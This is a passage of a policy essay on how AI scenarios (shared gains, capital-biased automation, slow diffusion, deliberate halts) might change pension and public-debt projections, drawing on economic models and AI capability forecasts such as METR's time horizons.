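| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | −2% | The richest fifth | +16% | About 126 |
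| Capital wins | 1 point | −6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | 126 |

When the gains are shared, debt is lower than in the baseline by 39 per cent of GDP. Higher tax revenue accounts for only 2 of these percentage points, while 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, an American pensioner's initial benefit reflects past wages, but it then rises only with prices, so pensioners fall behind workers when wages grow quickly. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this, and think the improvement in the budget may be partly an illusion.

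Inequality helps the budget because the rich pay higher tax rates. The average federal tax rate is 20.6 per cent for all households and 25.9 per cent for the richest fifth. The scenario that favours capital has twice as much extra growth but no less debt, because the government taxes capital more lightly. To estimate the tax rate on the extra income, Dynan and colleagues assume that half of it comes from new investments, taxed at about 10 per cent, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits. A company pays 21 per cent on those profits and its owners effectively pay 9 per cent on what remains, so the combined rate is 1 − (0.79 × 0.91), or 28 per cent. The average of 10 and 28 is 19, which they lower to 15 to allow for evasion.

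With a tax rate of 25.9 per cent on that income instead, debt in 2056 would have been about 81 per cent of GDP, lower than today. Debt rises above its present level in all four scenarios, but in the last one the cause is tax law, which Congress can change.

Some policy conclusions differ between scenarios. American governments have encouraged people to retire later because the population is ageing, and Congress has raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67. Dynan and colleagues suggest that if AI permanently left too few jobs, Congress might instead lower that age so that older workers make room for younger ones. In that scenario, raising it further would make the job shortage worse.

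For now, Dynan and colleagues favour policies that would be useful in several scenarios. Congress could revive, on a small scale, a lapsed programme that retrained workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade and topped up the wages of older ones who took worse-paid work. It could also begin buying a modest amount of company shares for the public. Both policies would be easier to expand in an emergency than to create. If the government waited until the gains from AI had clearly gone to owners of capital, those owners might be powerful enough to block any response. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not estimated what these precautions would cost if the disruption never came.

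Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, look only ten years ahead but include more of AI's possible side effects. An exceptional rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6 per cent of GDP to 2, but side effects could erase more than half of that gain. AI might help people live longer and so draw government pensions for more years. Displaced workers might need support, income might move from wages to capital, interest rates might rise, and there might be an arms race in military AI. Like Dynan and colleagues, they conclude that AI would improve the budget but probably not repair it.

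That agreement covers only a narrow range of futures. Even in the scenario that favours capital, the American economy grows only about one percentage point a year faster than in the official baseline, which is far below explosive growth, and most people still have jobs. Dynan and colleagues also leave out the possibility that AI has little effect, because it would raise no new problems for the budget. Their four scenarios are therefore best read as covering the more disrupted end of the ordinary future.

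### An ageing world with slow and fast automation

*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) uses a model that divides more than 150 countries into 17 regions. It is the latest of the models of ageing economies that Kotlikoff, an economist at Boston University, has built since the 1980s. Simulated people in each region grow up, work, save, retire and die by age 100. They have one of three skill levels, and their births, deaths and migration follow United Nations projections. Capital moves freely between regions. The model has more than three million equations, which a computer usually solves within two hours.

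AI enters the model as a "frontier technology" that uses more capital and less labour. Each region adopts it when doing so would raise output, which happens sooner where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. If automation continues at its recent pace, capital's share of American income rises from 34 per cent in 2017 to 37 per cent in 2050. It reaches 44 per cent in an accelerated scenario, where it grows about four times as fast, and 60 per cent in a transformative scenario, where it grows about ten times as fast. Skilled workers' share of income rises from 22 to 27 per cent at the recent pace but falls to 17 per cent in the transformative scenario. The share of the least skilled falls from 22 per cent to 16 per cent at the recent pace and to 10 per cent in the transformative scenario.

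Benzell and colleagues isolate the effect of population by running the model with the United Nations' 2017 projections and again with its 2024 projections, which include far fewer births, especially in China. At the recent pace of automation, using the newer projections lowers world output in 2100 by 10 per cent and reduces China's share of it from 25.6 to 14.9 per cent. The table uses the newer projections and compares the recent pace of automation with the transformative one.

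| Result for 2100 | Recent pace | Transformative |
|---|---|---|
| American share of world output | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| Chinese share of world output | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Real return on capital a year | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Output per person in sub-Saharan Africa, as a share of the American level | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| Fall in sub-Saharan output due to the newer population projections | 20% | 19.8% |

In the last row, lower population projections reduce African output by almost exactly the same proportion with or without transformative AI, so someone who studies only that effect could ignore the speed of automation. The gap between the richest and poorest regions widens in both columns, though much more with transformative AI. Investors move their money to the regions that automate, and poor regions with cheap labour may never adopt the technology. In earlier work that Benzell and colleagues cite, transformative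 AI made the American economy 71 per cent larger in 2050 but left world output almost unchanged.

Other conclusions reverse. At the recent pace, China and the United States are roughly level in 2100, while transformative AI puts the United States well ahead. Ageing normally makes capital plentiful, because older people have had time to save, which pushes the return on capital down from 5.9 per cent in 2017 to 1.6. Transformative AI creates so much demand for capital that the return rises slightly instead, to 6.1 per cent. For someone saving for a pension, 100 dollars grows over forty years to about 189 at the lower return and about 1,070 at the higher one.

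AI's effect on a pension system funded by a wage tax depends on how the government raises pensions as well as on the growth rate. Benzell and colleagues assume that pensions keep pace with national income per person. At the recent pace of automation, the American payroll tax must reach 28.2 per cent by 2100. In the transformative scenario, wages are 40 per cent of national income instead of 63. If pensions cost the same share of national income as in the first scenario, a rough calculation puts the tax at 28.2 × 63/40, or about 44 per cent. If pensions followed wages, the tax would stay near 28 per cent, but pensioners would fall far behind the owners of capital.

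### Six ways to include AI in one pension reform

Most pension ministries don't need a model with three million equations to include AI in their analysis. Simpler techniques take much less effort, and a proposed American reform shows what each one adds. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2026) calculates that raising the Social Security payroll tax by 4.42 percentage points, from 12.4 to about 16.8 per cent of wages, would close the system's funding gap for the next 75 years and leave a year's reserve.

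At a minimum, an analyst can state a caveat, such as "This increase is enough if output per hour grows by about 1.63 per cent a year and labour's share of GDP recovers to 61 per cent." Readers can then check both conditions over time. The caveat takes only one sentence, but it leaves open what Congress should do if either condition fails.

A shorter horizon removes most of the uncertainty. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) projects that the retirement fund can pay full benefits only until the last quarter of 2032. In Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, AI raises GDP by 5 to 9 per cent after ten years. The tax increase would supply about a quarter of the 16.8 per cent. Congress therefore has to find money or cut benefits by 2032 unless AI transforms the economy within six years. But a ten-year horizon is too short for deciding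 on the retirement age, because people need decades of notice, and it leaves out the later costs of an ageing population.

Discounting by a hazard rate keeps the long horizon but gives distant years less weight. At 4 per cent a year, the chance that the world is still ordinary is 78 per cent in 2032 and 25 per cent in 2060. Because pensions will cost more and more relative to wages, a constant tax rate collects more than they need at first and saves the excess for later. Discounting barely weakens the case for paying pensions in 2032, but it removes three quarters of the value of money saved for 2060. This favours a smaller tax increase now and further increases later. That would be a mistake if the savings kept their value after a transformation, as they might if interest rates rose.

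Separate scenarios take more work. The 16.8 per cent rate is enough if wages and benefits develop as the trustees expect. In any other future, ignoring the system's smaller sources of income,

required rate = 16.8 × (benefits ÷ wages)

where both are measured relative to what the trustees expect. The table applies this to the mid-2050s. Two rows borrow from Dynan and colleagues. Where the gains are shared, wages are 16 per cent higher, and benefits are assumed to rise half as much because only new pensioners' benefits follow wages. Where capital wins, there are 6 per cent fewer workers. In the last row, AI halves total wages.

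| Future | Wages | Benefits | Required tax rate | Increase from 12.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the trustees expect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16.8% | 4.4 points |
| Shared gains | 1.16 | 1.08 | 15.7% | 3.3 points |
| Capital wins | 0.94 | 1.00 | 17.9% | 5.5 points |
| AI halves wages | 0.50 | 1.00 | 33.6% | 21.2 points |

An increase of at least 3.3 points is necessary in every row, so people with very different views of AI could vote for that much today and disagree only about the rest. In the last row, the government would have to tax something other than wages, because no government is likely to take another fifth of the wages of people who have just lost half their income.

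Weighting the results by probability condenses such a table into one number. If, for illustration, the four futures have probabilities of 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent, the average increase is 6.1 points. A Congress that enacted it would have a 90 per cent chance of taxing workers too much and a 10 per cent chance of taxing them far too little. Shifting 5 percentage points of probability from the last future to the first would lower the average to 5.2. The average is thus most sensitive to the probability that forecasters know least about. Weighting is more useful for comparing two complete policies, each with its gains and losses in every future, than for averaging tax rates.

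The most demanding technique is to write the revision into the law. Dynan and colleagues suggest automatic triggers, such as public purchases of shares that begin once capital's share of income passes a set level. For Social Security, Congress could raise the tax by 3.3 points now and schedule the remaining 1.1 points for 2035, with a provision to cancel them if wages are by then well above the trustees' forecast. If labour's share of GDP stayed below 50 per cent for three years, a tax on capital or consumption would automatically fund part of pensions.

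Such a trigger is hard to design. Labour's share fell by 3.7 points between 2020 and 2025, so a trigger set at 59 per cent would already have gone off even though AI had not transformed the economy, but one set at 40 per cent might act only after millions of people had lost their jobs. A trigger can also respond to the wrong effect of AI. Britain's forecasters assume the state pension age will rise to 69 on a timetable that keeps retirement at 32 per cent of adult life. If AI lengthened lives and also left too few jobs, such a rule would keep older people at work just when Dynan and colleagues would want them to retire. A later Congress can also repeal any trigger, most easily when the people it would tax have become powerful.

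### Today's institutions in a transformed future

Jan Kulveit, who researches the risks of advanced AI, makes the main objection to this approach in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. Economists who model a world with artificial general intelligence often change a few numbers, such as the growth rate or labour's share, and leave the structure of society unchanged. In their models, people still own the machines, courts still protect property, states still collect taxes, and markets still serve human customers. Kulveit thinks AI capable of transforming the economy would probably change these things too. If so, a row labelled "transformative" describes an ordinary future with a few numbers changed, which can mislead readers more than admitting ignorance would.

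The objection does little to weaken Dynan and colleagues' analysis. Their most disruptive scenario is mild enough that Congress, the tax system and Social Security could plausibly survive it, and they do consider how power might change. They quote the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argue that once most people lose economic power to AI, they will lose political power too. But Dynan and colleagues leave out regulation and national security, and in all four scenarios the government can still tax whoever owns the machines.

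The problem is much more serious for Benzell and colleagues. In their transformative scenario, births and deaths follow the same United Nations projections as in every other scenario, so neither AI medicine nor mass unemployment affects how long people live or how many children they have. The modellers also set each region's retirement age in advance. The faster automation runs only until 2050, and the United States keeps its technological lead over China for the rest of the century, which is the main reason it dominates in 2100. The model can show that capital flows to whoever has the best machines, but the modellers assumed who that would be.

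Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models a far more radical change in work. It assumes that computers can do every economically valuable task, given enough computing power. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Growth then depends on how fast computing power grows.

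A worker's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. If a computer that could replace an accountant costs 5 dollars an hour to run, no employer will pay an accountant much more than that for the same work. Output keeps growing but wages do not keep up, so labour's share of income approaches zero even if wages do not. If total wages stayed at 60 while output rose from 100 to 6,000, labour's share would fall from 60 per cent to 1 per cent. A payroll tax could then fund almost none of a pension that kept pace with national income.

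Restrepo therefore avoids one part of the objection, since the labour market in his model is very different from today's. But he still assumes that computing power trades at a market price and that its owners collect the income. Whether a pensioner in that world is rich or destitute depends on who owns the computers and whether a government can tax them, and the model isn't designed to determine either. If the machines pursued goals of their own, or a small group used them to seize the state, that would matter far more to the pensioner than labour's share of income.

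Economists can reply that a model is meant to isolate one mechanism. If Restrepo had changed property, government and work all at once, nobody could tell which change produced the result, and with so many possible societies to choose from, he could have obtained almost any result he liked. Their second reply, that property, markets and states survived the industrial revolution, is weaker because those institutions changed greatly. Most industrial countries extended the vote and created public pensions as they industrialised or afterwards. Dynan and colleagues themselves point out that major economic transformations have often led to new fiscal institutions, and think AI may do the same. Factories in the industrial age also needed workers, which gave workers bargaining power they would not have in Restrepo's world.

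The first reply succeeds if the modeller states the condition. "If courts still enforce ownership, labour's share will approach zero" is useful even to someone who doubts the condition. An analyst can also vary the institution across scenarios. Suppose the American government put 100 dollars per worker into company shares to protect pensions. If AI stays ordinary, the fund earns a modest return. If capital takes most of the income and owners keep their legal rights, the fund might grow tenfold, just when payroll tax revenue is collapsing. If those rights collapse, it is worth nothing. Any such fund can insure pensioners against the loss of wages only while the institutions that would honour it survive.

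## How likely an ordinary future is and what it would contain

A pension ministry can compare scenarios without deciding which to expect. The best-known case for expecting an ordinary future is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, as electricity and the internet did.

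If they are right, an analyst who leaves out transformative AI isn't supposing anything special. The ordinary future is simply the forecast.

### Speed limits at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt an older theory of how innovations spread. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn them into products, individuals learn to use the products, and firms, professions and governments reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster research does little to speed up the later stages.

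Narayanan explained these limits to economists at a World Bank conference, transcribed in *ABCDE 2025* (2025). He argued that models had improved so fast because developers trained larger ones on more of the internet, and that this had mostly ended. Further progress would need experience from real use, as it did with self-driving cars. Engineers had to get a car to drive 100 miles reliably, collect data from those miles, and improve it until they trusted it for 1,000. Each tenfold step took a couple of years. The chess program AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed every human player after a few hours of playing against itself. Narayanan expects progress in law and medicine to resemble progress in self-driving cars, and much of what a model would need to learn in those fields is secret or has never been written down.

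Turning a good model into a good product is also slow. Narayanan described an AI agent that could order food by itself but sent it to the wrong address. People tolerate a voice assistant that plays the wrong song one time in ten, but not one that wastes their money that often. Test results understate this problem because the skills that are easiest to test are often the ones AI does best. For example, a model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

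People then have to change their habits. Narayanan observed that he still forgets to settle arguments with a Google search, 25 years after Google appeared. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the essay, quotes the essay's example of a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

The slowest step in adopting a new technology is reorganising work around it. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their factories to use it. If AI makes software very cheap to write, each company might eventually write its own instead of buying a standard product, but that would mean rebuilding a whole industry. Law and politics can delay adoption even longer. Air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the last century, although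 the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may one day be able to do most of the tasks people now do at a computer. They still expect people to have jobs, increasingly in telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Narayanan gives the example of radiologists, who the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago would be made obsolete by AI. Demand for them has risen instead, even though they use AI enthusiastically. Narayanan thinks the hardest work to automate lies between the tasks in a job description, so counting the tasks AI can do overstates how many jobs it can take.

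### How much "normal" promises

Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, since cars and social media had effects that nobody foresaw. AI companions and the delusions some users develop with chatbots had already surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many predicted had not happened. They added that even if AI stopped improving, its social effects over the next three to five years were "anyone's guess".

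The forecast therefore gives little support to an analyst who merely extends trends. Someone planning schools for an ordinary 2035 should still expect AI to change how pupils spend their evenings, whom they confide in and which qualifications employers trust, even if the planner can't say how.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also covers less time than a pension projection needs. When asked about 2027, they say the world will look much as it did in 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They sketch a world with much more advanced AI but say they don't know what would follow it, just as someone at the start of the industrial revolution could not have predicted computers. A ministry can use their view of the pace of change, but can't get a wage forecast for 2060 from it.

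Several decades of gradual change could also add up to a transformation. The industrial revolution took generations, and AI must have comparable effects to count as transformative. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, objects that a gradual start wouldn't show that AI's effects will resemble those of earlier technologies. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly therefore has good reason to think 2035 will be ordinary, but much less reason to think the same of 2075.

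Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a prescription as well as a prediction, because they want people to keep AI under control and limit what it is allowed to do on its own. *Lab vs. Life* reduces their essay to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no quick route to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and the choice is not to hand over control to get the benefits sooner. A forecaster has to estimate whether people will make that choice.

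The review also suggests why they might not. Earlier technologies forced firms to reorganise, but a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt itself to the firm. Cautious companies could also lose business to reckless ones, as taxi firms did to Uber. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that liability, regulation and customers' preferences would restrain reckless companies. They admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, particularly if AI becomes able to repeatedly improve itself.

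### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. METR (2026) had found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizons of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

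Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, had reported this pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a large share of their computing power for the newest training methods. It had not slowed by November. Narayanan's claim in 2025 that the period of rapid advance had mostly ended also looks wrong.

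The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR had earlier measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

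Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. METR's November tests also included work that needs judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results.

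The gap is wider in companies' own records. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated length for September is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He acknowledges objections, including that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the recorded tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, a gap that large suggests that messy work is much harder for AI than tests are.

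The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal records, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR concluded that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding that no visible bottleneck would stop the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. This is an early form of the self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor said would make them more likely to be wrong.

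### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its forecast dates within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. The table compares their forecasts with an earlier one from the same group and with one Scott Alexander made before the assessment.

| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | When |
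|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April | Write code so well that a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Do research so well that the company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Beat top experts at virtually every task and be able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
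| Alexander, 2026 | Be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |

These forecasts have changed a lot, and several times this year, which is too often for a ministry to rewrite its pension law after each update. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had just moved the median in the first row forward from late 2029. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave even odds that AI would replace human researchers before 2029. In his model at that time, the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's work had a probability below 4 per cent. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent.

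Even if AIs replace human researchers, progress might not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosive feedback loop will follow. A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would still need computers to run their experiments. Davidson thinks the speed-up so far rules out the strictest versions of this limit, but a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

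Every milestone in the table concerns what AI could do or how AI companies would use it, and none is a transformation of society. Sarma and colleagues' distinction between capability, deployment and social change therefore matters even if every date in the table is right. Lifland and colleagues could be right about 2027 while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the decades that follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise traces much of the disagreement about AI and jobs to how fast the technology will improve and how much obstacles will delay its adoption.

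### Why the economy has changed so little

Measured effects on productivity have been small. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI yields about a quarter more than an hour without it, so

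gain in productivity = share of hours worked with AI × gain in each of those hours

If people came to use AI for a fifth of their working hours, with the same gain in each hour, productivity would rise by 5 per cent. Spread over ten years, that is about half a percentage point a year, as in three of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios. This would help a pension system, but it would not be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

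The gain per hour may have grown since. In 2025 Narayanan cited a study in which software engineers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. By late 2026 METR thought AI was responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. But a company that builds AI faces the lowest barriers to using it, so its experience shows what is possible more than what is typical. Official forecasters still expect little. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, expects a gain of 0.1 percentage points a year.

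Even large gains within a job can fail to benefit the wider economy, partly because small error rates add up. If a process has twenty steps and AI gets each right 95 per cent of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time, and somebody has to find the errors. Competition can also cancel out gains. For example, two law firms that both use AI to write longer arguments may leave their clients no better off.

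The most important reason is that the work AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain. If AI made 30 per cent of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, people would need 70 per cent of the time they needed before, so output per hour would rise by 43 per cent. Spread over fifteen years, that would add about 2.4 percentage points a year to growth, which is a boom but far from explosive growth. If AI made 90 per cent of the work instantaneous, output per hour would rise tenfold, and at 99 per cent it would rise a hundredfold.

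Small gains today are therefore compatible with a transformation later, because most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the work. The main disagreement is over whether that part will be automated, which productivity figures from 2024, or even 2026, can't settle. Narayanan and Kapoor think it consists of judgement, responsibility and coordination, which are the hardest to automate and which people may refuse to hand over. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that exceeds the best experts at virtually everything, which would leave few human bottlenecks except where law or preference kept people in the work.

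### Five, fifteen and fifty years

To estimate the chance of an ordinary future, an analyst needs both the chance that AI will be able to do most cognitive work by some date and the chance that, if it can, society will have been transformed by then. The two hypothetical analysts in the table agree about the technology and disagree only about adoption. The numbers are illustrative and are based on the simplifying assumption that society is transformed only if AI has this capability.

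| Years ahead | AI can do most cognitive work | Society transformed, if so: fast adoption | Chance of an ordinary future | Society transformed, if so: slow adoption | Chance of an ordinary future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 88% | 2% | 99% |
| 15 | 85% | 55% | 53% | 15% | 87% |
| 50 | 97% | 90% | 13% | 60% | 42% |

Over five years, both analysts can plan mainly for an ordinary future. Laws, buildings and contracts change slowly enough that a ministry setting next year's school budget needs to pay more attention to AI products than to forecasts of superintelligence. It should still have an emergency plan, because a 12 per cent chance is significant.

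Whether life is still ordinary in fifteen years depends almost entirely on how quickly AI is adopted. A teenager choosing a degree, or a town deciding whether to build a secondary school, will still be living with that choice in 2041. One analyst puts the chance of a transformation by then at nearly even, and the other at about one in eight. Evidence about how firms use AI would help more than another record AI score on a mathematics test.

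Neither analyst can safely forecast an ordinary future fifty years out. Even if adoption is slow, such a future is less likely than not, because AI would have decades to spread. Only someone who doubts that AI will ever do most cognitive work, or who thinks people will permanently keep it in a supporting role, can forecast an ordinary 2076 with confidence. METR's trend isn't a useful guide this far ahead. If the time horizon grew tenfold a year for five more years, it would exceed a thousand years of full-time work, so anyone extending the trend needs to explain why it would continue.

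### Why the future stayed ordinary

Whatever kept 2050 ordinary would affect more than AI, as a great war would in the earlier example. An analyst might, for example, give an ordinary 2050 a probability of 35 per cent by adding the chances that each of four routes is the main reason for it: a technical stall (10 per cent), a deliberate halt (8), a war or economic collapse (5), and slow diffusion (12).

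If 2050 is ordinary, the chance that a halt, war or collapse kept it so is 13 out of 35, or about 37 per cent. That is almost three times the analyst's initial estimate of 13 per cent, because assuming an ordinary 2050 excludes the futures that AI transformed, which include most of the peaceful and prosperous ones.

Suppose the hypothetical pension system has 2.25 workers per pensioner in 2050. If wages grow at the forecasters' trend of 1.2 per cent a year, the required contribution is 15 per cent. The table replaces that single trend with a guess at wage growth for each route.

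| Why 2050 is ordinary | Share of ordinary futures | Wages up to 2050 | Required contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | 34% | Grow 1.6% a year | 13.7% |
| Technical stall | 29% | Grow 1.2% a year | 15.0% |
| Deliberate halt | 23% | Grow 1.0% a year | 15.8% |
| War or collapse | 14% | No growth, and a tenth fewer workers | 22.2% |

The average of the four, weighted by their shares, is about 15.8 per cent, so the trend forecast is only slightly too low on average. But a contribution of 15 per cent falls short in the last two rows, which make up 37 per cent of ordinary futures, and in the last row it falls short by nearly a third. A minister who asked why the future was ordinary would therefore keep a reserve, rather than extend the trend and announce that the system was sound.

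Even the row for a technical stall may be too optimistic. Investors have spent heavily on AI, and if the technology disappointed them, a financial crash could hold wages down for years. A halt might also turn out worse than its row suggests if governments agreed to it only after AI had displaced many office workers.

School planners face the same problem in choosing subjects as in setting budgets. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will be 29 in 2050. A planner extending past trends might prepare for ever more programmers. With slow diffusion, that child may spend a career specifying and checking work that AI does, and would need broad knowledge to notice its mistakes. After a halt, employers might again want people who can write software themselves. After a war, the country might be short of nurses, electricians and teachers, and the schools short of money to train them. Reading,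 arithmetic and the ability to learn a new trade are useful in all of these futures, so teaching them is a safer choice than an expensive programme to train specialists for one.

The 37 per cent share of ordinary futures that involve a halt, war or collapse depends heavily on the figure for slow diffusion. If an analyst who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor raises that figure from 12 to 60 per cent and leaves the other routes alone, the share falls to 16 per cent. On this analyst's view, technology normally spreads slowly, so nothing needs to prevent a transformation, and extending current trends is a reasonable first guess. If the figure for slow diffusion is 1 per cent, as it might be for someone who expects AI to overcome every barrier quickly, the share rises to 54 per cent. That person would do better to base a pension forecast on a treaty or a war than on last year's growth rate.

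### Whether a halt could last

Events in 2026 have made a deliberate halt more plausible, although it is the easiest of the four routes to dismiss because companies and countries have strong reasons to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei also listed five things he thinks AI legislation must include.

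OpenAI has proposed pacing development by a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text during the main part of its training. According to Wissner-Gross (2026) in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, Anthropic published its own figures in reply but warned that this measure misses improvements from later training. The two companies are arguing about how to measure a slowdown, which suggests that at least one of them thinks a slowdown is possible. Lifland and colleagues go further and call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

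The AI forecasters' forecast of 2027 assumes that no political decision substantially slows AI development. It is therefore as conditional as the pension forecasters' figures, which leave out AI even though it could overturn them.

A halt that kept society ordinary until 2050 would have to last for most of 24 years and include every country able to train advanced models. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's weeks-long delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A ban in one country would also cause little delay, because models that anyone can download trail the best ones by three to six months, according to an estimate Wissner-Gross cites.

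Enforcement may also be getting harder. Computing power is the easiest thing for regulators to monitor, because it needs large buildings and a lot of electricity. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and Anthropic wants rules to start at a tenth of that. If better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, inspectors will have to monitor ever smaller data centres.

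The 8 per cent in the example can allow for all this. Alexander gives a 40 per cent chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in time. If one in five such pauses came early enough and lasted long enough to keep 2050 ordinary, the chance of that route would be 8 per cent. If half did, it would be 20 per cent. With the other routes unchanged, the probability of an ordinary 2050 would then be 47 per cent, and more than half of that would come from a halt, war or collapse.

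### Comfortable improbabilities

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky warned people who share his fear of AI against reasoning inside comfortable improbabilities, which means choosing an unlikely assumption under which their plans would work, then thinking only about the world where it is true. People trying to prevent a catastrophe risk preparing for a world that probably doesn't exist and no longer noticing the one they live in. A pension forecaster who privately expects transformative AI by 2040, but has spent years refining a table for an ordinary 2060, could be making the same mistake.

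A 35 per cent chance of an ordinary future is substantial, slightly higher than the chance of rolling a five or a six on a die. At that probability, the earlier policy that costs 20 and returns 100 only in an ordinary future has an expected gain of 15.

However, analysts usually assume more than that the future will be ordinary. If the policy produces its benefit only when wages also follow something like their past trend, it depends on slow diffusion or a technical stall, which together have a probability of 22 per cent. The expected gain then falls to 2. If workers' share of national income must also recover, as the American trustees assume it will, and this has a 70 per cent chance in those futures, the combined probability is about 15 per cent and the policy has an expected loss of nearly 5. Each of these assumptions sounds reasonable, but they are unlikely to all hold.

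So Yudkowsky's warning applies to a policy once the combined probability of everything it needs falls below the policy's break-even point, which differs between policies. A five-year budget is safely above its break-even point even for an analyst who expects fast adoption. A pension reserve depends on fewer assumptions than a policy that relies on the wage trend, because it could help whether AI spread slowly, stalled or was stopped by treaty. It would be most valuable after a war, if the savings survived.

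## Which problems and remedies survive a transformation

The policy that costs 20 and returns 100 in an ordinary future is worth its cost only if that future is likely enough, because the policy returns nothing after a transformation. If it returned 30 after a transformation, it would be worth its cost at any probability. Analysts who disagree about how likely an ordinary future is may therefore still agree on a policy, if they can work out how a transformation would change its returns.

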